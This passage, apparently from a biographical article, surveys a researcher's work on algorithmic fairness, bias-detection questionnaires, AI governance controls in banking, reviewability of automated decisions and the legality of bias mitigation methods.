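For the later step of assessing impact, Lee and Singh drew a chart of seven imaginary fraud models, similar to Lee's chart for mortgages. One model catches the most fraud but has a false positive rate of 35 per cent for minority religious groups. Another catches nearly as much with a rate of 30 per cent, and they suggest that a company might choose it instead. But this model would still perform very badly at the fraud rate the developer gave. Of 10,000 claims from minority religious groups, about 200 would be fraudulent and 9,800 honest. The model would wrongly flag 2,940 of the honest ones, so even if it caught every fraud,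 at least 93 per cent of its flags in those groups would be wrong. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that comparing models can make the best of several bad ones look reasonable unless the company also considers using none of them.

Lee and Singh then surveyed practitioners, who read the questionnaire with their own work in mind. Of the 105 people who started the survey, only 29 finished it. Eighty-six per cent (probably 25 of those 29) agreed the questionnaire could help them "proactively diagnose" unexpected problems, and 62 per cent thought it would fit easily into their existing processes. It scored 65.3 out of 100 on a standard usability scale, between the averages for products that people call "OK" (50.9) and "good" (71.4).

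Lee and Singh acknowledge that the people who finished were probably more interested in fairness than most practitioners. They also measured opinions about the questionnaire, not how many biases it uncovered. A stronger test would give two groups of developers the same project, give only one group the questionnaire, and compare the problems they found. The insurance case does at least show that a developer can name specific risks when asked specific questions.

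Three respondents wanted a scoring system, and one observed that "engineers like a quantitative approach." Another wanted ten bullet points. Lee and Singh resisted adding a score because it would require a weight for each risk before anyone had studied that risk's effects. They also argue that a checklist suits known tasks, such as a pilot's checks before take-off, whereas developers looking for bias don't yet know what they will find. One respondent considered the questionnaire irrelevant because their data did not involve humans, and gave a well-known set of handwritten digits as an example. Lee and Singh replied that people had written those digits, and that researchers had predicted writers' nationality from their handwriting.

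### Whether ethics is technical work

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) criticises the demand for scores, among other things, but blames the toolkits. The researchers narrowed a list of 57 AI ethics toolkits to 27 and studied the kind of work each prescribed. Technology companies had produced 16 of them. Most presented ethics as technical work for individual developers, even when they also called for a wide range of people to take part. One Microsoft toolkit, for example, listed marginalised populations among the people to consider, but gave no guidance on how to identify or involve them.

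The second part of the criticism is about power. A data scientist who finds a serious problem may be unable to delay the product, and colleagues under pressure to finish may not want to hear about it. The researchers found that toolkits gave almost no advice on this. They grouped Lee and Singh's review with studies of whether toolkits are usable and meet people's needs, and argued that better usability would not be enough.

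Lee's findings agree with much of this. Her interviews and surveys showed that practitioners needed to involve colleagues without technical training, and she and Singh warned against assuming that the best solution is always technological. Several of their suggestions for the insurer concern staff training and recruitment rather than the model. Two survey respondents said that their organisations put no resources into addressing bias, because managers were unaware of it or saw little business reason to care. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* describes this kind of obstacle, which a questionnaire does not remove.

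Lee's own tool is also open to some of the criticism. The developer of the fraud model, not a claimant, answered the question about harm and guessed that honest people might feel persecuted. Lee and Singh allow for outside assessors, but they mention customers mainly as people to whom a company might later justify its model. *Seeing Like a Toolkit* objects to this role, in which the people affected receive information but can't change the design. Lee might reply that companies already have procedures for managing risk, so a tool that fits those procedures is more likely to be used. That is probably true, but the procedures exist to protect the company, whose interests won't always match those of its claimants.

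Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues point out in *☑ Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* that earlier studies had concentrated on the practical difficulties of using toolkits. It remained unclear whether the toolkits made developers reflect more on the harm their models could do. A toolkit could satisfy every request in Lee's surveys without prompting that reflection.

### Two remedies for dialect bias

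Most of Lee's Cambridge studies were about finding bias, but one, *Differential Tweetment* (Ari Ball-Burack, Lee, Jennifer Cobbe and Singh, 2021), tested ways to reduce it in software that detects harmful tweets. Some of these systems flag tweets in African American English more often than tweets in the English typical of white Americans. One cause is the training data, because if the people who label the examples mistake dialect for abuse, a model will learn to make the same mistake.

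The researchers adapted two existing bias mitigation methods, which are changes to a model's data, training or outputs meant to reduce unfairness. Preferential sampling repeats some borderline examples in the training data and removes others until tweets in each dialect are equally likely to have the label "harmful". Adversarial debiasing trains a second model to identify a tweet's dialect from the first model's predictions. It also trains the first model to classify tweets accurately while making their dialect as hard as possible to identify.

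Both methods kept most of the original accuracy and in many cases reduced the bias against African American English. But the effects varied widely between datasets, so a company couldn't assume that a method that worked in a published test would work on its own platform. Ball-Burack and colleagues also questioned whether such systems were reliable enough for important decisions, since they performed poorly even before anyone tried to correct them.

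Preferential sampling also assumes that the dialects should have equal rates of harmful tweets, much as Leininger and colleagues assume equal rates of good outcomes in their corrected mortgage data. The assumption is easier to defend for tweets, because the labels themselves are suspect and overcorrecting doesn't leave anyone with a loan to repay. However, overcorrecting does let more abuse through, which could also hurt black users.

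### Models rented from a provider

The tweet study showed that a remedy may not carry over to new data. A similar difficulty arises with AI as a service, in which cloud providers rent ready-made models to customers, who build them into their own products. Many customers choose these services because they lack the data or expertise to train a model themselves. In *Out of Context*, Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) classified the services by how much freedom they leave the customer, and examined how each kind could lead to bias or other harm.

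They argue that a service designed to suit everyone often conflicts with the idea that fairness depends on context. Suppose a provider rents out a speech recognition model that makes more mistakes with some accents. One customer uses it to caption cooking videos, where the mistakes are a nuisance. Another uses it to transcribe job interviews and rank the candidates, where they could keep people from being hired. The provider could publish error rates for each accent, but it can't decide what gap is acceptable without knowing the use. The second customer knows the use, but may be unable to see the training data or change the model.

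This limits what Lee's questionnaire can do. One of its questions is whether a third party produced any of the recorded features, and a customer who rents a model to score job candidates would have to answer yes. Lee and Singh suggest asking outside data suppliers to document how they collected their data and what biases it may have. A large insurer might have enough bargaining power to get this documentation, but a small firm renting a standard service probably wouldn't. The small firm could still test the model on its own applicants before relying on it, if it had enough of them and knew which groups they belonged to.

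## Deloitte practice, accountability research and later career, to 2026

Lee advised companies on problems like these while she was studying them. During the doctorate she spent one day a week at Deloitte and the other six on research, under a scheme that lets staff cut their hours if a partner agrees. She told Deloitte, for its profile of her, that everything she published came from difficulties she had seen clients face, and that the research made her a better adviser. By then, in about 2022, she was a senior manager and the AI ethics lead in Risk Analytics. Another Deloitte biography from her time as a doctoral student describes her as leading the firm's UK services on the risks of AI products.

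Much of this work went into tools that tested clients' models for fairness, explainability (whether people can understand why a model gave a result) or robustness (whether it still works when the data are unusual). Lee also led the development of Deloitte's AI governance framework, which covers how a company oversees its AI systems, and of the controls library that goes with it.

A control is a safeguard against a particular risk, such as a rule that a lawyer must check the licence before a team builds open-source software into a product. A controls library is a catalogue of these safeguards. In a gap analysis, a company compares the catalogue with what it already does to find which safeguards it lacks. A bank might discover that it tests credit models for accuracy before launch, but that nobody has the job of comparing approval rates between groups afterwards.

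### Fitting AI into a bank's risk management

*Innovating with Confidence* (Lee, Floridi and Denev, 2020), a commentary in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, described how such controls could work in a bank or insurer. Alexander Denev also worked at Deloitte, which paid for part of the research. Financial firms already have a risk management framework, a set of procedures for finding, reducing and monitoring risks of every kind. Lee and colleagues argue that firms can adapt this framework to AI instead of building a new one. The article covers four stages: design, build, launch and monitoring.

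At the design stage, the firm decides what counts as AI. The definition should include rented models, because a bank is still responsible for what its chatbot does when the chatbot runs on another company's software. The firm then decides which inputs a model may use, much as Lee had proposed in 2019. Income is acceptable, but an applicant's email provider may not be if it correlates strongly with race and nobody can explain its link to risk. Insurers had already faced calls for a boycott over such practices after an investigation found that drivers named Mohammed were paying up to £919 more for car insurance than men with typically white English names.

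Lee had also wanted a stricter test for essential products, and here she and her colleagues connect that idea to six questions that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) asks about unfair pricing. The regulator asks how vulnerable the customers are, how badly the practice affects them and how many it affects. It also asks whether the pricing is transparent, the product is essential and society regards the practice as unfair.

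Dropping an input can also backfire. After an EU ruling stopped car insurers from pricing by sex, the gap between men's and women's premiums in Britain widened from £27 to £101. Lee and colleagues attribute this to insurers' use of proxies such as occupation, though a before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the change the proxies caused. They add that the new prices may be fairer if they reflect real differences in risk.

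Financial firms usually divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence": the staff who run a product, the risk and compliance teams who challenge them, and the internal auditors who check both. Lee and colleagues want all three involved throughout a model's life. If a team changes its definition of fairness while building a model, the firm should treat this as a material change and record who approved it, which makes it harder to switch metrics quietly so that the model passes.

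Before launch, the firm needs a "kill switch" to stop the model and a plan for returning to manual work. Lee and colleagues also suggest that a lender approve some applicants who fall just short of its cut-off, to learn whether they repay. This directly addresses the missing repayment data that troubled Lee in her earlier work on lending. The lender has to absorb some defaults, and it learns nothing about applicants far below the cut-off.

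After launch, the firm should watch for warning signs such as complaints about unfair credit decisions. It may also need to limit how far the model can disadvantage a vulnerable customer with unusual circumstances.

The scheme draws heavily on the FCA's guidance for algorithmic trading, and the analogy is weakest for fairness. A faulty trading program can lose a lot of money within minutes, so the firm will soon notice. But a credit model that rejects good borrowers from one group may look normal and make a profit, and the people it rejects rarely know how it treated anyone else. Nobody would use the kill switch unless the firm had already decided how large a gap between groups should trigger it. Lee and colleagues tell firms to choose a suitable metric and justify it, but they don't say how to set that level.

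### What a reviewer needs to see

The UK government has published a Deloitte case study, *Enhanced due diligence processes for third-party models*. Deloitte doesn't say which of its staff did the work. The client, a financial firm, wanted to develop products with a supplier that had its own machine learning model, but the client's risk committee wanted reassurance first. At the client's request, Deloitte examined the supplier's data, how it had developed the model and how the model produced its outputs. The client considered the findings when deciding whether to approve the product, but Deloitte did not give a formal assurance opinion.

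The supplier gave Deloitte full access to its documents and assigned someone to explain them, but the reviewers found that the supplier had documented its processes and controls poorly and did not understand what kind of records a review requires. Deloitte relates the exercise to three of the government's five principles for AI, not including fairness.

An algorithmic audit is a structured examination of an automated system, its records and its controls against stated criteria. The supplier's case shows that auditors can have all the access they want and still lack evidence. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) set out the records an organisation should keep so that others can check its decisions, a goal they call reviewability.

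Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing an official's decision usually asks whether the official reached it properly, for example by considering every relevant fact and no irrelevant ones, rather than whether it was right. Officials have no general duty to give reasons, so courts have long reviewed decisions without a full account of the official's thinking. Cobbe and colleagues think a reviewer can similarly learn a great deal about an automated decision without understanding the model's inner workings.

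But an explanation of the model alone can miss the source of a problem, such as the staff recommendations behind FHA loans in the mortgage study. Cobbe and colleagues therefore divide the whole process into 12 steps, and suggest records for each:

| Stage | Step | Examples of records |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | Problem definition | The system's purpose and justification, minutes of board meetings |
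| | Impact assessment | Who carried it out, what they found, what the organisation did about it |
| | Procurement | Contracts, checks on suppliers, rights to inspect them |
| Model building | Data collection | Where the data came from, which alternatives the team rejected |
| | Pre-processing | How the team filled in missing values, which proxies it chose and why |
| | Training | Methods tried and discarded, settings of the final model |
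| | Testing | Definition of fairness, results for accuracy, fairness and security |
| Decision-making | Deployment | Operating procedures, staff training |
| | Use | Data entered, the model's output, what the human user saw and did |
| | Consequences | Quality checks, how the applicant heard the result, what followed |
| Investigation | Audit | Reasons for the audit, its methods and findings, any repairs |
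| | Disclosure | What the organisation released, to whom and on what legal basis |

The records of use should show what happened, since staff often depart from the manual. Procurement matters because a supplier may refuse to cooperate later. In Australia, an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated a rental subsidy, because the system belonged to a third party that claimed intellectual property rights.

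Cobbe and colleagues want organisations to keep only information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the person who will use it, whether that is a regulator, a court or the company's own compliance team. Irrelevant logs can overwhelm a reviewer, and detailed records about individuals may leak or attract the interest of the police. This approach is sensible, but it lets the organisation choose what to keep, and an organisation that suspects a problem has a reason not to record it. Administrative law also works partly because a court can overturn a public body's decision. A customer of a private lender has no equivalent procedure, and Cobbe and colleagues accept that records achieve little unless someone has the power to act on them.

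Lee returned to the impact assessment step in 2022. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to assess the risks of some uses of personal data before they begin. In *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments*, Janssen, Lee and Singh (2022) argued that official guidance concentrated on data protection and included too little on other fundamental rights. They proposed an assessment in four phases. An organisation first defines the system's purpose and who is responsible for each part of it, then assesses the risks in its development. It then justifies any possible infringement of rights as proportionate and, last, adopts measures to reduce the risks.

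The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a similar duty for some users of high-risk systems, including lenders that score people's creditworthiness. In *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, the European non-profit ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights warn that an assessment must inform decisions to deploy a system, "not merely justify them after the fact". The third phase of Lee's framework is the most exposed to that danger, because a company that has already paid for a system will want to find its risks proportionate.

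### Monitoring customers for misuse

These reviews check the organisation that makes the decisions. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020), which Lee co-wrote, considered whether the provider of a rented model could tell that a customer was misusing it. A customer might use the same face recognition service to sort holiday photographs or to track a crowd, but the provider sees only a stream of requests.

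The researchers proposed several warning signs. A very high rate of requests, or images with many faces in them, could indicate mass surveillance. Repeated searches for one person in pictures from many places could mean the customer is tracking them. A customer who also uses an object recognition service, and keeps finding placards in the same images as faces, may be watching protests. The provider could also look for sudden changes in a customer's behaviour, much as security software looks for intruders. Some of the data would be easy to collect, because providers already count requests for billing.

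Innocent customers would also show these warning signs. For example, a newspaper sorting its pictures of a demonstration would look much like a police force identifying the marchers. Javadi and colleagues say the signs only show where to look more closely, and they did not test how often the signs would be wrong.

They also found that European law discouraged providers from looking. Images of faces can reveal sensitive information, so a provider would probably need explicit consent to examine them, but it couldn't work out whom to ask without examining them first. The law also protected companies that passively hosted illegal material, but only until they knew about it. Javadi and colleagues doubted that this protection covered AI services, but if it did, a provider might prefer to "play dumb". The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has since weakened that incentive. A hosting company no longer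 loses its protection merely because it searches for illegal content in good faith, though it must still act on what it finds.

### Whether companies can use bias mitigation methods

Researchers have published hundreds of bias mitigation methods. In their 2024 paper, Waller and colleagues argued that many are impractical and that some could break the law. They thought it unclear whether anyone used these methods in real decisions. They relied on published research and did not survey companies, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody uses them.

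The first practical difficulty is that most methods require data on each person's protected attribute, which companies often haven't recorded, sometimes because they wrongly believe that the law forbids it. Many methods also handle only one attribute with two values, such as male and female. A company that uses such a method to bring selection rates for men and women closer together may widen the gap between racial groups. Published tests offer limited reassurance because the results can change with the dataset (as in the tweet study), the model, or the way the researchers divided the data.

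A recruitment example shows the legal difficulty most clearly. Ten men and ten women apply for a job, and the company can interview six people. Its model picks four men and two women, so the women's selection rate is half the men's, well short of the 80 per cent in the American test. A bias mitigation method changes the selection to three men and three women, which brings the ratio to 100 per cent. But if the method used the candidates' sex, one man has lost an interview and one woman has gained one because of their sex. Waller and colleagues call this positive discrimination, which is generally unlawful in Britain. The Equality Act permits "positive action", meaning proportionate steps to help a disadvantaged group, but they doubt this would often cover changes to individual decisions.

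They consider American law more permissive. That is doubtful for hiring, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex, and a court might treat a model's output as a test result.

With numbers this small, the original gap is also weak evidence of bias. If the company had drawn the six names at random, it would have got an uneven split about 63 per cent of the time.

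Suppose a hiring model underrated women because the company had hired few of them in the past. Training it on better data could raise a qualified woman's score without using her sex to assess her. Replacing a selected man with a woman after the model has finished is much harder to defend. Waller and colleagues therefore see the greatest danger in methods that adjust a model's outputs, though they think any method with access to the protected attributes carries some risk.

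Leaving the model alone also carries legal risk, since unequal results can amount to indirect discrimination. Under British and EU law, a rejected candidate would first have to show that the system disproportionately harmed a protected group. The company would then have to disprove the link or justify the practice. Courts have decided few cases about algorithms, so nobody can be sure which systems they will find unlawful.

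Waller and colleagues want anyone who invents a bias mitigation method to publish answers to ten questions with it. In shortened form, they are:

| Practical questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|
| Which protected attributes does it need, and can they have more than two values? | Which legal definition of fairness does it address? |
| Which models does it work with, and does it need access to their inner workings? | Does it work when data on protected attributes are incomplete? |
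| Which fairness metrics does it improve, and why those? | Could it cause unlawful positive discrimination? |
| How well does it perform on different data and models? | Does it comply with the rules of the sector? |
| What are the trade-offs? | How does it affect people's ability to understand the system? |

The last legal question reflects a concern that a correction adds another layer to explain. Waller and colleagues suggest more research on detecting bias through explanations of a model's decisions, so that people can judge each case in context. Lee, Cobbe and Singh had warned in 2021 that such explanations often leave out what matters most. The two positions are compatible if explanations help find a suspicious input and the other records show how it got there.

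In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) proposed a similar remedy for existing methods. Each sheet describes one piece of software in a standard format, including how it defines fairness, which data and models it works with and where people have tested it. The researchers published 24 sheets on a searchable website. They had also checked the documentation of 20 methods from five toolkits. For 13 of them, the documentation did not make clear whether the method could handle more than a simple two-valued attribute, which is the first question on Waller and colleagues' list.

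The sheets are easier to put into practice, because someone other than a method's inventor can fill them in and users can search them by task. But they have no section on the law. A recruiter could learn from a sheet that a method handles both sex and race, but would still need to ask a lawyer whether the method can legally be used to change who gets an interview.

### Position since the doctorate

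Lee's last known position, from about 2023, was senior manager and AI lead in risk advisory at a "Big 4" firm (Deloitte, EY, KPMG or PwC), according to a speaker biography from The AI Summit London. The biography doesn't name the firm, but Deloitte is by far the most likely, given her earlier posts. According to the biography, she had completed her doctorate and was still volunteering for DataKind UK as an ethics adviser. Cambridge's website still lists her as a PhD student, which is out of date.

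By 2025, Deloitte described Lewis Keating, a director, as its UK Trustworthy AI lead. This doesn't show that Lee had left, since Keating's title and rank differ from hers. Her 2024 paper with Waller lists her under Cambridge's computer science department and doesn't mention an employer. Lee has made no known public statement about generative AI or the most advanced AI models.
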